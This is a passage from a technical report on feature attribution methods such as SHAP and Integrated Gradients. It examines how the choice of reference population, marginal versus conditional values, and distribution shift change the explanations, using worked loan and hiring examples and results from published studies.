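Narrowing the reference population can also change an attribution from positive to negative. In another example from Woźnica and colleagues, a model estimates the market value of the goalkeeper Yuriy Lodygin, whose reflexes are rated at 82. His reflexes raise the estimate more than any other attribute when he is compared with all footballers, and raise it by less when he is compared with all goalkeepers. They lower it when he is compared with the most valuable goalkeepers. The comparison with all footballers is useless for advising him on what to improve, since it mostly reflects that outfield players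 have poor goalkeeping reflexes.

In other cases, a narrower population makes a feature more prominent. When Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained an older man's predicted mortality by comparing him with other older men, age and sex mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. Being active is more unusual, and so more protective, among older people.

A population can also be so wide that most of its members are irrelevant. Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a person a low chance of earning more than 50,000 dollars a year. When they drew reference values uniformly from the whole possible range, capital gains scored −0.79 and no other feature scored more than 0.04 in either direction. When they used real people as the reference, capital gains scored −0.03. The person had no capital gains, and neither did over 90% of the people in the data, but almost all the imaginary people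 in the uniform reference did.

### Choosing the population by clustering

Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the comparison population by clustering people on features that are meaningful but that they can't change. They use a clustering algorithm to divide the participants of a US health survey into eight groups by age and sex, and explain each person's prediction against their own group. Members of a group barely differ in age and sex, so these features get low scores and the explanation concentrates on features a patient might be able to change.

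To test this, they replaced features with the average values of older men, in the order given by the scores, and recorded how the prediction changed. Scores computed against the cluster of older men did much better than scores computed against the general population. But this kind of test favors attributions that share its replacement values, as the Deletion measure did for baselines. The result confirms that the scores reflect a comparison with older men, which is what Chen and colleagues wanted to check, but it can't show that this comparison is better than one with the general population.

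Clustering on sex would be a serious mistake in an audit. If the moving company compares its applicant only with other men, 44% of whom don't lift well, the scores are 0 for sex and 0.44 for lifting. The explanation then leaves out sex, even though the model hires no women.

Merrick and Taly instead score the input against each reference case separately and then cluster the cases that give similar scores. This reveals differences that the average hides. For the highly educated person with the low predicted income, education scored only −0.01 on average but −0.47 against a group with 2% of the reference cases. Capital gains scored −0.70 against another group, with 4%. The largest group, with 55%, gave scores near zero for every feature because its members resembled the person. However, the groups are specific to the person being explained, so a feature's group scores for two people generally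 refer to different populations.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) goes furthest in tailoring the comparison population to the individual. It compares each rejected applicant with the 100 most similar people whom the model accepts. In its illustration, one feature protects an applicant against rejection when the applicant is compared with the training data, but contributes to the rejection when the applicant is compared with similar people who were accepted. The applicant could read the first result as advice not to change that feature.

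The evaluation used simulated users, who changed the top-scored features until the decision flipped. On three datasets, users more often needed a smaller change with these scores than with scores computed against a fixed population. Some of this advantage may come from how the methods decided whether to raise or lower each feature. The new method chose the direction from the similar accepted people, while the competing methods used only the feature's overall correlation with the outcome. The best number of neighbors varied from 10 to 100 across datasets.

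Explanations of this kind suit an applicant who wants to get a loan next time, but they are a poor basis for comparing two applicants, because each applicant's scores are relative to a different population. Baselines that depend on the input have the same problem.

### How many reference cases

Software rarely uses the whole population. Albini and colleagues note that SHAP by default takes a random sample of 100 cases from the data it receives. Merrick and Taly report that the official implementation of KernelSHAP, the version for arbitrary models, gives a warning if the user supplies more than 100 cases.

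The decomposition shows how much error this causes. Since the score is an average over reference cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for an average applies:

$$\bar\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where N is the number of sampled cases and s_i is the standard deviation of the single-case scores. The interval requires no further runs of the model if the analyst has already computed those scores.

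Merrick and Taly applied it to a model of hourly bicycle rentals, which predicted 210 rentals for nine o'clock on a May evening. With 100 reference cases, the hour of the day scored −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set as the reference, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The first interval implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals, so an analyst would need roughly 2,600 cases for a margin of ±5. Two separate samples of 100 from the same population would give scores more than 20 rentals apart about a quarter of the time. Anyone comparing scores between two populations should therefore rule out sampling error first.

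A simple remedy for sampling error in comparisons between two inputs is to use the same reference sample for both. If the model is a sum of curves, one per feature, the error cancels completely because the difference between the two attribution scores doesn't depend on the reference. Some error remains if the model has interactions.

The hour's scores had a standard deviation of 130 around an average of only 3, and in more than 60% of the single comparisons the hour had the largest score of any feature, ignoring signs. It scored +140 against a group of quiet hours that made up 28% of the reference cases and −247 against a group of very busy hours that made up 10%, and these almost cancel in the average. Removing the busy group from the reference would raise the average score from 3 to about 30, so a small score can be very sensitive to the comparison population.

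Two reference populations can have almost the same distribution for every variable and still produce different explanations. Woźnica and colleagues show this with a model that predicts heart disease. They modified its reference data while keeping each variable's distribution almost the same, then compared partial dependence curves, which show the average prediction when one feature is set to each possible value in turn. One feature's curve rose clearly with the original data, but the trend disappeared with the modified data. They did not test SHAP scores, but the height of this curve at the input's own value is the v(S) that SHAP uses when only that feature is present, so the scores can change too. A company that chooses its own reference data could use this to hide a pattern from an auditor.

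### A new question or a fault?

Researchers disagree about whether this dependence is a defect. In *Rational Shapley Values*, Watson (2022) argues on philosophical grounds that it is not. Watson holds that the appropriate explanation depends on who wants it and what they will do with it, such as suing a firm for bias or improving a credit score. Watson rejects the idea that an explanation can be good regardless of context, but also the idea that all explanations are equally valid.

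Watson therefore computes Shapley values only against a "relevant subspace", the cases that have the outcome the person has in mind and meet any conditions the person sets. For example, someone who wonders why their credit score is average and not good might want a comparison with people of similar age and income who have good scores. Watson writes that each of three ways to fill in missing features is "the right answer to a different question". The same can be said of comparison populations, so the scores of 0.05 and 0.45 for being male don't conflict.

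Critics reply that a score explaining one prediction should depend on how the model behaves near that input. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that marginal-value SHAP runs the model on unfamiliar combinations of features, where its outputs may have little to do with what it learned. The next section discusses this problem. A more general objection applies even if every combination is realistic.

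In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who sees only the attribution and must decide which of two claims about the model is true, for example whether slightly increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. The user's decision rule has two accuracy rates, one for when the first claim is true and one for when the second is. For a coin toss, these rates sum to 1. They prove that no rule can guarantee a higher sum if the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are, and the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

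A model with one feature shows why. Let the input be x = 2 and the only reference case be 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(2) − f(0), whatever happens in between. Three models made of straight segments are enough:

| Outputs at 0, 1 and 2 | Score | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 | +1 |
| 0, 3, 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 4, 1, 2 | −2 | +1 |

The first two models have the same score, but a small increase in x would raise the output of one and lower the output of the other. The first and third are identical from x = 1 upward, yet their scores have opposite signs. With several features, linearity lets us repeat the construction for each feature separately. The construction fails if the model has to be a straight line, because anyone who knows the reference can then compute the slope from the score, so the theorem needs a rich class of models.

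The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads users about a typical trained model. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which are not complete and which succeeded in some of the experiments on eight datasets. Bilodeau and colleagues, who ran those experiments, advise users to define the task first and then, where possible, to run the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task. A lender who wants to know whether another year in the job would help an applicant can add a year to the applicant's time in the job and rerun the model.

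Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, tested the objection with simulated patients in three groups, with 1,000 patients in A and 5,000 each in B and C. In the first dataset, the outcome for everyone was X₁ + 0.2X₂. In the second, the outcome changed to X₁ − 0.05X₁X₂ for group C only. They trained a neural network on each dataset and used SHAP to explain both networks' predictions for the same patient at the center of group A, where the formula was the same in both datasets. With the first dataset, SHAP gave both features positive scores. With the second, the score for X₁ rose and the score for X₂ turned negative. The pattern was much the same when they applied SHAP to the true formulas instead of the trained networks, so training errors were not the cause.

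Gajewski and colleagues call this a shift in the global data distribution. In this report's terms, it is concept shift followed by retraining, because the rule linking features to outcomes changed for group C and the second network learned the new rule. The experiment therefore shows that SHAP scores respond to distant changes in the model, but it does not test what happens when only the reference population changes.

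Their alternative, VARSHAP, keeps the Shapley formula but measures uncertainty instead of the average output. It varies the missing features at random around the input's own values and computes the variance of the model's output. A feature's score is the average change in that variance when the feature returns to its actual value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} w_S\,\bigl(\operatorname{Var}(S\cup\{i\}) - \operatorname{Var}(S)\bigr)$$

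In the experiment, the VARSHAP and LIME scores for the patient in group A were more consistent between the two datasets than the SHAP scores.

VARSHAP has not escaped the data, however. The random variation has variance ασᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance of feature i in the training data and α is a setting. For a linear model the score is

$$\phi_i = -w_i^2\,\alpha\,\sigma_i^2$$

Suppose the lender's model is f = 2a + b with α = 1. If the training data have a variance of 4 for years in the job and 9 for years at the address, the scores are (−16, −9) and the job matters more. If the lender keeps the same model but switches to data in which the variance for the job is 1, the scores become (−4, −9) and the address matters more. Adding a constant to every value of a feature doesn't affect these scores, but changing its spread does. An analyst could prevent this change in ranking by using the same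 variances for every dataset.

The linear formula contains neither the applicant's values nor the sign of the weight, so every applicant gets the same scores, and the scores don't show whether a long time in the job counted for or against an applicant. They sum to minus the total local variance rather than to the difference between two predictions.

The test results also don't clearly favor VARSHAP. Across three datasets and many quality measures, its two best versions had an average rank of 3.39, against 3.74 for KernelSHAP with sampled reference data. Their lead came mainly from measures of stability and simplicity. KernelSHAP ranked first on the three standard faithfulness measures but last on variants of two of them that use black as the replacement value, so the ranking again depended on the scoring baseline. One of the two best VARSHAP versions varied each feature as widely as it varies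 in the training data, so it was barely local.

Defenders of the contrastive reading can answer that the SHAP scores should have changed. Suppose the lender's applicant at (3, 4) is compared with one person at (1, 1), which gives scores of (4, 3). Retraining then lowers the output by 2 for everybody with a year or less in the job and changes nothing else. The model is the same around the applicant, but the scores become (6, 3), because the applicant's lead over the other person has grown from 7 to 9 and the extra 2 points come from tenure. Complete scores must add up to the difference between the two predictions, so when the reference is far from the applicant, they can't also be insensitive to changes in the model there.

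That answers the objection that the score is wrong, but people can still misuse it. Practitioners use SHAP to find spurious features and to advise people how to get a different decision, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also covers both tasks. Kumar and colleagues accept Shapley explanations only in narrow settings where the explanations have a clear interpretation. Someone reading a chart labeled "importance of income" can't tell from the label that the comparison population is defaulters, and if the software draws a new reference every month, the comparison changes without anyone choosing it.

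A pragmatic defense like Watson's justifies each explanation separately, but it does not justify comparing scores computed against different populations.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the reference population determines how local SHAP is. Every made-up input takes each feature either from x or from a reference case. If all the reference cases lie within a certain range of x on every feature, so do all the made-up inputs, and two models that agree within that range must get the same scores. Albini and colleagues move toward this by using accepted neighbors as the reference. But a narrow reference can miss important effects, as a very local baseline did for the network whose output goes flat at 1. A rejected applicant whose nearest accepted neighbor is far away has no local comparison that would explain the rejection.

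## Correlated features and unrealistic inputs

After choosing a reference population, an analyst must still decide whether SHAP should fill in an applicant's missing features from everyone in it (marginal values) or only from people who match the applicant on the features that are present (conditional values). Both methods give the same attributions when the features are independent. If the features are dependent, the choice of method determines whether a change in correlation alone can change the attribution.

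Take the moving company's first pool again (10% women who don't lift well, 40% men who don't, 50% men who do), but with a model that hires every man and ignores lifting. Merrick and Taly compute its scores for a man who lifts well. The average output is 0.9 and his is 1, so the scores must sum to 0.1. With "male" present, the output is 1 whether or not "good lifter" is present too. The two versions differ when only "good lifter" is present. Marginal values draw his sex from the whole pool, so the expected output stays at 0.9. Conditional values draw it from the good lifters, who are all men, so the expected output rises to 1. His conditional score for lifting is then

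$$\phi_{\text{lifting}} = \tfrac12(1 - 0.9) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.05$$

and his score for being male is also 0.05. The marginal scores are 0.10 for being male and 0 for lifting.

Other pools can have the same 90% men and 50% good lifters but a different link between the two:

| Pool | Men among good lifters | Conditional scores (male, lifting) | Marginal scores (male, lifting) |
|---|---|---|---|
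| No woman lifts well | 100% | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.10, 0) |
| Lifting is unrelated to sex | 90% | (0.10, 0) | (0.10, 0) |
| Every woman lifts well | 80% | (0.15, −0.05) | (0.10, 0) |

With conditional values, a feature that the model ignores can count in the man's favor, against him, or not at all, depending on who else applied. Conditional values therefore fail even configural invariance. Marginal scores don't change here because the model has no interaction. In a model with an interaction, correlation in the reference affects marginal scores too, as it did for the product of two features.

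Conditional values let correlation into linear models as well. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, derive the scores for linear models with normally distributed features. For the lender's model f = 2a + b, with averages of (1, 1), equal variances and a correlation of ρ, they come to

$$\phi_a = \left(2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\right)(a - 1) - \rho\,(b - 1)$$

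The slope for years in the job now depends on the correlation, so metric invariance fails. The score also depends on years at the address. The applicant at (3, 4) gets scores of (4, 3) when ρ = 0 and (3, 4) when ρ = 0.5, while the marginal scores are (4, 3) in both cases.

Attributions even depend on which columns the data includes. If the company's data had no column for lifting, the man's sex would score 0.10. Adding the column halves that score in the pool where no woman lifts well, although the model doesn't use it. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect in a health survey of 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, body mass index received credit and the other features lost some of theirs.

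### Inputs that never occur

There is nevertheless a serious case for conditional values. To compute the marginal scores in the first pool, the software has to ask what the model would do with a woman who lifts well, and the pool contains none. A hand-written rule has an answer. A trained model also returns a number, but nothing in its training made that number sensible. (Photographs from a new camera may be unfamiliar to a model too, but they are real, and the next section deals with them.)

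Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, illustrate the problem by splicing some pixels of one handwritten digit into others, which produces images that nobody would write. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to label images with many random black pixels as dogs. Its explanation for a real photograph of a dog would then partly reflect that tendency.

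Frye and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features, where each feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 99% of the cases all the features agreed, and in the rest the first five showed the opposite value from the other 15. A detector learned to find these outliers perfectly. An explanation counted as correct if it gave those five features the five highest scores. Marginal values failed for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds when there was more. Conditional values failed far less often.

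They attribute the errors to uncontrolled behavior on unfamiliar inputs, but that seems doubtful. About half the reference cases have the opposite switch setting, so splicing produces rows that mix zeros and ones. These rows really are outliers, and the detector correctly flags them. The problem is that marginal replacement destroyed the pattern the explanation was supposed to reveal. The conditional values also had an advantage, since Frye and colleagues calculated them from the formula that generated the data, which analysts rarely know.

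A harder argument to answer is that a lender could retrain its model and see the marginal scores jump even though no applicant's decision changed. Suppose every applicant has spent as many years in the job as at the address. The models 2a + b, 3a and 3b then give every real applicant the same output, and training could produce any of them. For an applicant at (4, 4), with averages of (1, 1), the marginal scores are (6, 3), (9, 0) and (0, 9), while the conditional scores are (4.5, 4.5) for all three models. More generally, removing features in a way that runs the model on unrealistic inputs can hide the model's use of a feature.

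However, conditional values don't produce a stable ranking in such cases. The two features tie at 4.5, so estimation noise determines which comes first. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that conditional rankings remain unstable when two features play symmetrical roles and have equal effects. Its experiments are weaker evidence because they used a mode of the SHAP software that does not compute true conditional values.

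Integrated Gradients evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs along its path, since a point halfway between a baseline and a photograph may look like nothing in the training data. *FRInGe* lists several alternatives to the straight-line path. One of them, Manifold Integrated Gradients, takes the shortest path along a surface that a generative model has learned from the data. According to *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025), this keeps the explanation within the data distribution. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) derives the path from the explained model instead. This requires no generative model, but the path may not stay close to real data.

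When the path follows the data, the scores depend on how features vary together. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the straight line from (0, 0) gives (½, ½). If real cases lie along the curve x₂ = x₁², the path along that curve gives (⅓, ⅔), and if they lie along x₂ = √x₁, the scores are (⅔, ⅓). The baseline, input and model are the same in all three calculations. For a linear model the path makes no difference, because the gradient is the same everywhere.

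### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the main argument for marginal values. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the software. Sex and lifting may be linked in the world, but anybody can change one entry in the software and leave the others alone, and the entries are the only causes of the output. To find the effect of an entry, the analyst should therefore set it to the applicant's value and draw the others from their usual joint distribution, without conditioning. Marginal values are calculated this way, which requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world.

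Lundberg and Lee used marginal values only as an approximation to conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal values are the correct ones to use and that attempts to improve on the approximation were a mistake. Software has moved toward their view. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, use marginal values by default.

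Chen and colleagues argue that neither marginal nor conditional values are right in general. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". To show when marginal values are useful, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans and replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with averages, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when marginal values were used to rank the features. But for a linear model, marginal values are measured from the same averages that this test uses as replacements, so they were guaranteed to do at least as well as conditional values. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature at a time. Someone who moves house for a better job changes several at once, and neither kind of value predicts the result without further causal assumptions.

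Chen and colleagues support conditional values with an example that uses the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of these genes and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40, because credit spread to genes that the lasso had dropped. A researcher deciding which genes to test next cares little which of several correlated genes a model happened to pick. The researcher could also switch to an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated genes. Chen and colleagues found that marginal scores then spread the credit as well.

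Frye and colleagues make the link to the data precise. If a model's outputs equal the true probabilities, then with conditional values

$$v(S) = p(y \mid x_S)$$

so the scores describe what each feature reveals about the outcome, and every other perfect model gets the same ones. They checked this with a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten yes/no features about other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional importances of the single forest.

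These purposes can conflict within one audit. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, and conditional values gave credit to the other seven. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature. Chen and colleagues consider the same behavior useful, because a lender may have deleted sex from the data while other columns still reveal it. Marginal values suit checking whether a model uses a column, while conditional values suit checking whether its decisions track a characteristic such as sex. An analyst comparing one model's scores in two populations should use marginal values and a shared reference to keep changes in correlation from affecting the comparison.

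People who read the explanations probably wouldn't notice a wrong choice. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of representing missing features, including marginal and conditional values, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. None of the eight made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation, but explanations made the participants more confident.

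### Estimating conditional values

Marginal values are easy to compute from a table of reference cases. Conditional values require cases that match the applicant, and exact matches quickly become scarce. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input whose every value is unique in the data. Whichever feature is added first then identifies that input and is assigned the whole difference from the average, so all features get equal scores. The lender's applicant would get (3.5, 3.5) whatever the model's weights. Recording tenure in days instead of years could be enough to cause this. Averaging over near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be.

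Analysts therefore estimate the conditional expectations with another model. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN, a network pre-trained on synthetic tables that does not need retraining for each subset of features. On measurements of abalone, a shellfish, with an average correlation of 0.89 between features, TabPFN's error was 1.14, compared with 8.68 for marginal Shapley values. On wine data with an average correlation of 0.20, TabPFN was little or no better than marginal values, with errors from 0.129 to 0.145 compared with 0.145. A random forest had a much lower error on the wine data, 0.071.

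The error measure is the squared difference between the full prediction and the estimate of v(S), and the true conditional expectation minimizes it by definition. These results therefore show how badly marginal values approximate conditional ones when features are strongly correlated, not that marginal values explain the model worse. They also show that the choice of estimator matters, so an analyst comparing conditional scores between two datasets has to consider estimation error as well as correlation. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that shapr and xplainfi, two packages for computing conditional importances, provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees.

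### How far the scores can move

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how much the scores can change when the input or the model changes slightly. For two inputs x and x′ and d features, Shapley scores satisfy

$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f,x')\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\,(L + 2BM)\,\|x - x'\|$$

L is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change, and B is the largest size of that output. M measures how fast the distribution of the missing features changes with the values of the present ones. The term 2BM applies only to conditional values, so the bracket is just L with a single baseline or marginal values.

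Lin and colleagues give a formula for M when the features are normally distributed. With two standardized features and L = B = 1, the bracket is 1 if the features are independent, about 2.2 at a correlation of 0.5, and about 4.1 at 0.9. Conditional scores are thus less stable when the input changes, because a small change in one feature can also change the method's estimate of the others.

The comparison reverses when the model changes from f to f′:

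$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f',x)\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\;\max_z |f(z) - f'(z)|$$

With marginal values, the maximum is taken over all inputs z, including impossible ones, while conditional values restrict it to inputs that can occur. Lin and colleagues tested this on two logistic models with weights of (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1), using data in which the first two features were identical, so the models agreed on every real case. The models' conditional scores were almost the same, but their marginal scores could differ widely. The advantage of conditional scores shrank as the correlation between the two features was weakened.

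The bounds describe the worst case and are often loose. For two identical features, the bound on conditional scores is infinite, but the scores changed moderately in the experiments. Lin and colleagues also found that networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gave steadier scores when the input changed. This held for all three ways of filling in features.

Similar reasoning limits how much marginal values can change under a new reference population, which neither bound covers. Suppose the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the probability of any group of cases differs by at most t between the two populations. Then each v(S) changes by at most t. Each score is an average of differences between two such values, so it changes by at most 2t.

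Conditional values have no such protection, because only a few cases may match the feature values being conditioned on. For example, a pool might have 10% women and only 0.2% of applicants who lift well, all of them men. Replacing half of those men with women who lift well changes 0.1% of the pool. For the model that hires every man, this lowers a good lifter's conditional score for lifting from 0.05 to −0.20, while the marginal score stays at 0.

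### Enforcing known rules

*RelShap*, published in August 2026, rules out some impossible inputs without estimating a full conditional distribution. It looks for functional dependencies, where one column determines another. For example, in a table with both age and life stage, an age of 35 always goes with "middle". When age is present and life stage is missing, the method fills in "middle" and takes the other missing columns from a reference case as usual. In the paper's example, a model refuses a 35-year-old a loan. Ordinary SHAP ranks life stage first, with a score of 0.23, partly because it runs the model on 35-year-olds labeled "older". *RelShap* gives life stage a score of zero and ranks age first.

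The paper tests this with a model whose output on valid inputs depends only on whether age exceeds 50. On inputs that break the rule, the output also includes an arbitrary term, which the researchers gradually increased:

| Method | Feature combinations that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP with marginal values | 31.8% |
| Restriction to an estimated region of realistic data | 5.1% |
| Estimated conditional values | 4.8% |
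| RelShap | 0% |

RelShap always gave age the larger score. The other methods ranked life stage first for some people, and KernelSHAP did so more often as the arbitrary term grew. The test is ideal for RelShap because the arbitrary term affects the model's output only on inputs that RelShap never evaluates. The test is more informative about the two estimated methods because it shows that even a violation rate of about 5% can change which feature ranks first.

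On nine datasets, standard estimators broke at least one functional dependency in 64% to 74% of the feature combinations they evaluated. Enforcing the dependencies often changed the three top-ranked features. The average distance between the old and new top three was 0.45, on a scale from 0 (the same three) to 1 (none in common), which was only 0.06 more than the paper's baseline for random changes in ranking. The real datasets have no known correct ranking, so the size of the change can't show that the new rankings are better.

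RelShap handles exact rules but not tendencies. In the moving company's pool where no woman lifts well, neither sex nor lifting ability determines the other, because men may or may not lift well and poor lifters may be men or women. Given only functional dependencies, RelShap would keep the marginal scores of (0.10, 0) and would still run the model on women who lift well.

Its scores can be comparable between populations if the reference is the same and the rules are true by definition, like those linking age to life stage. But the software also finds rules in the data, and according to the paper, small datasets can produce spurious ones. If every 35-year-old in the records of one of two branches is self-employed, the software may treat that as a rule for that branch but not for the other. Analysts who compare the branches should therefore choose one list of rules for both before computing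 any scores.

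## Experiments with shifted images and texts

Attributions can change when the explained inputs change, even if the model, the attribution method and the reference stay fixed. Researchers have studied this with reviews from other websites, distorted photographs, rescaled brain recordings and X-rays from other hospitals.

Different inputs should often get different attributions, so a changed map is not necessarily a fault. The lender's model scores an applicant higher for five years in the job than for three, and an explanation that left out this difference would be wrong. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical imaging, treats consistency under small changes as the first step toward a good explanation, and compares maps across radiation doses and rotation angles. But if noise in a low-dose scan keeps the network from detecting a tumor, a faithful map should change.

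Researchers use several controls to separate justified changes in attributions from faults. They keep only inputs whose prediction stays the same after the shift, compare the attributions with random ones, or align the attribution maps, for example by rotating the original map along with the image.

Correct attributions can change even when the prediction doesn't. With reference averages of (1, 1), the lender's applicants at (3, 4) and (4, 2) both score 10, but their correct attributions are (4, 3) and (6, 1). Experiments on image classifiers often have a weaker control, because researchers check only that the most likely class stays the same. If the output for that class falls from 10 to 6, completeness requires the attributions to sum to 4 less.

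### Faithfulness scores on unfamiliar texts

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested whether attributions remain faithful when the texts come from a new source. They trained BERT, a language model, separately on six collections of reviews: SST (single sentences), IMDB (movies), Yelp, and three categories of Amazon products. They tested each model on its own collection and on two others, which gives 12 shifted pairs of training and test collections.

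Their two measures of faithfulness use the probability p of the predicted class. Comprehensiveness is the drop in p when the top-scored words disappear, as a share of the drop when the whole text disappears:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{text without top words})}{p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{blank text})}$$

Sufficiency is 1 minus the same kind of ratio, computed by keeping only the top words instead of removing them. In both measures, negative drops count as zero and higher scores are better. Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged each measure over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

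They compared gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, attention weights, attention weights scaled by their gradients, and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a blank input. They expected faithfulness to fall on unfamiliar texts, but it often rose. The comprehensiveness scores for the model trained on Yelp are typical:

| Test texts | DeepLIFT | Scaled attention | Random scores | DeepLIFT minus random |
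|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| SST | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| IMDB | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

DeepLIFT seems to become more faithful on texts from outside the training domain, but random scores improve by about as much, so its lead over them stays at 0.04. The comprehensiveness of random scores rose in 10 of the 12 shifted pairs, while their sufficiency rose in only 4. When the model trained on musical instrument reviews was tested on pantry reviews, random scores reached 0.27. Gradient times input only matched that, and DeepLIFT and plain attention scored lower. DeepLIFT sometimes did worse than random scores even within the training domain, with 0.10 against 0.13 for digital music. Only scaled attention beat random scores in every case.

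Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend using an attribution method on unfamiliar texts only if it beats random scores on those texts, which is sound advice. They also suggest that a larger margin over random scores means a more faithful explanation. This works for comparing two methods on the same texts, but not for comparing one method across domains.

An example shows why. Suppose the log-odds of a positive review, log(p/(1 − p)), are the sum of the words' weights, and a blank text has a probability of 50%. An attribution method finds words that carry half the evidence in every text, while random selection finds words that carry a quarter. The only difference between the domains is that the model is surer of itself on familiar texts:

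| | Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the full text | 6 | 2 |
| Comprehensiveness of the method | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Comprehensiveness of random scores | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Lead over random | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The explanations are equally good in both domains, but the score more than quadruples. At log-odds of 6, the probability is so close to 1 that losing half the evidence barely lowers it, whereas at log-odds of 2 it falls noticeably. Welzel and colleagues raised the same problem about countries near the top of a scale. Subtracting the random score doesn't solve it, because the domains differ in scale as well as offset. The lead over random still triples. Measuring the drop in log-odds would solve it here, but only because this model is a simple sum.

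Chrysostomou and Aletras did not test what caused the rise in their random scores. Confidence is one possible cause. Text length is another, since 2% of a sentence may be less than a word while 2% of a long review may include several. Whatever the cause, faithfulness scores can differ between domains because of the metric alone.

They also tested whether the faithfulness scores predict how well a classifier performs when trained on only the words an attribution method ranks as important. If the method finds the words that matter, that classifier should be accurate. But only 4 of the 36 rank correlations between faithfulness and the classifier's accuracy were significant, and both correlations for the Yelp model on SST were −0.67. The test is weak because, with five methods, a correlation has to be about 0.9 to be significant.

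The same difficulty affects comparisons between models. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) retrained models on these datasets to be more robust. Comprehensiveness on SST rose from 0.19 to 0.22 even for random attribution scores, though the study averaged over slightly different shares of removed words.

*On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2022) tested eight attribution methods on six text classification tasks, using test texts from a different period than the training texts. Faithfulness rose for some methods and fell for others, and an attention-based method was the most stable. An offset common to all methods can't explain changes in opposite directions, so the choice of method also mattered. In tabular data, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) found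 that the structure of a fixed fraud detector's explanations changed only slightly over four later periods, with the share of the top five features falling from 0.18 to 0.17.

### Insertion and Deletion on unfamiliar photographs

The measures for images have the same weakness. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, explained a classifier of bird species on familiar photographs (CUB), photographs from another bird collection (NABirds), pictures of objects that are not animals, and distorted versions of the familiar photographs. They scored the explanations with Insertion, where higher is better, and Deletion, where lower is better. One of the methods they tested, HSIC, measures how strongly the output depends on each image region:

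| Photographs | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| CUB (familiar) | 0.684 | 0.065 |
| NABirds | 0.372 | 0.034 |
| Objects | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| CUB, distorted | 0.142 | 0.025 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that explanations degrade badly under shift. Their Insertion scores suggest this, but their Deletion scores improved on all three unfamiliar datasets. Both measures are areas under a curve of the predicted class's probability, so if every probability halves, both scores halve, and the explanations look worse by Insertion but better by Deletion. On NABirds, Insertion fell to 54% of its original value and Deletion to 53%, almost exactly what a less confident classifier would produce with equally good explanations. On the other two datasets, Insertion fell much further than Deletion, so lower confidence alone can't explain those results. The study didn't test random attributions on the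 same photographs, which would have helped separate the effect of lower confidence from that of worse explanations.

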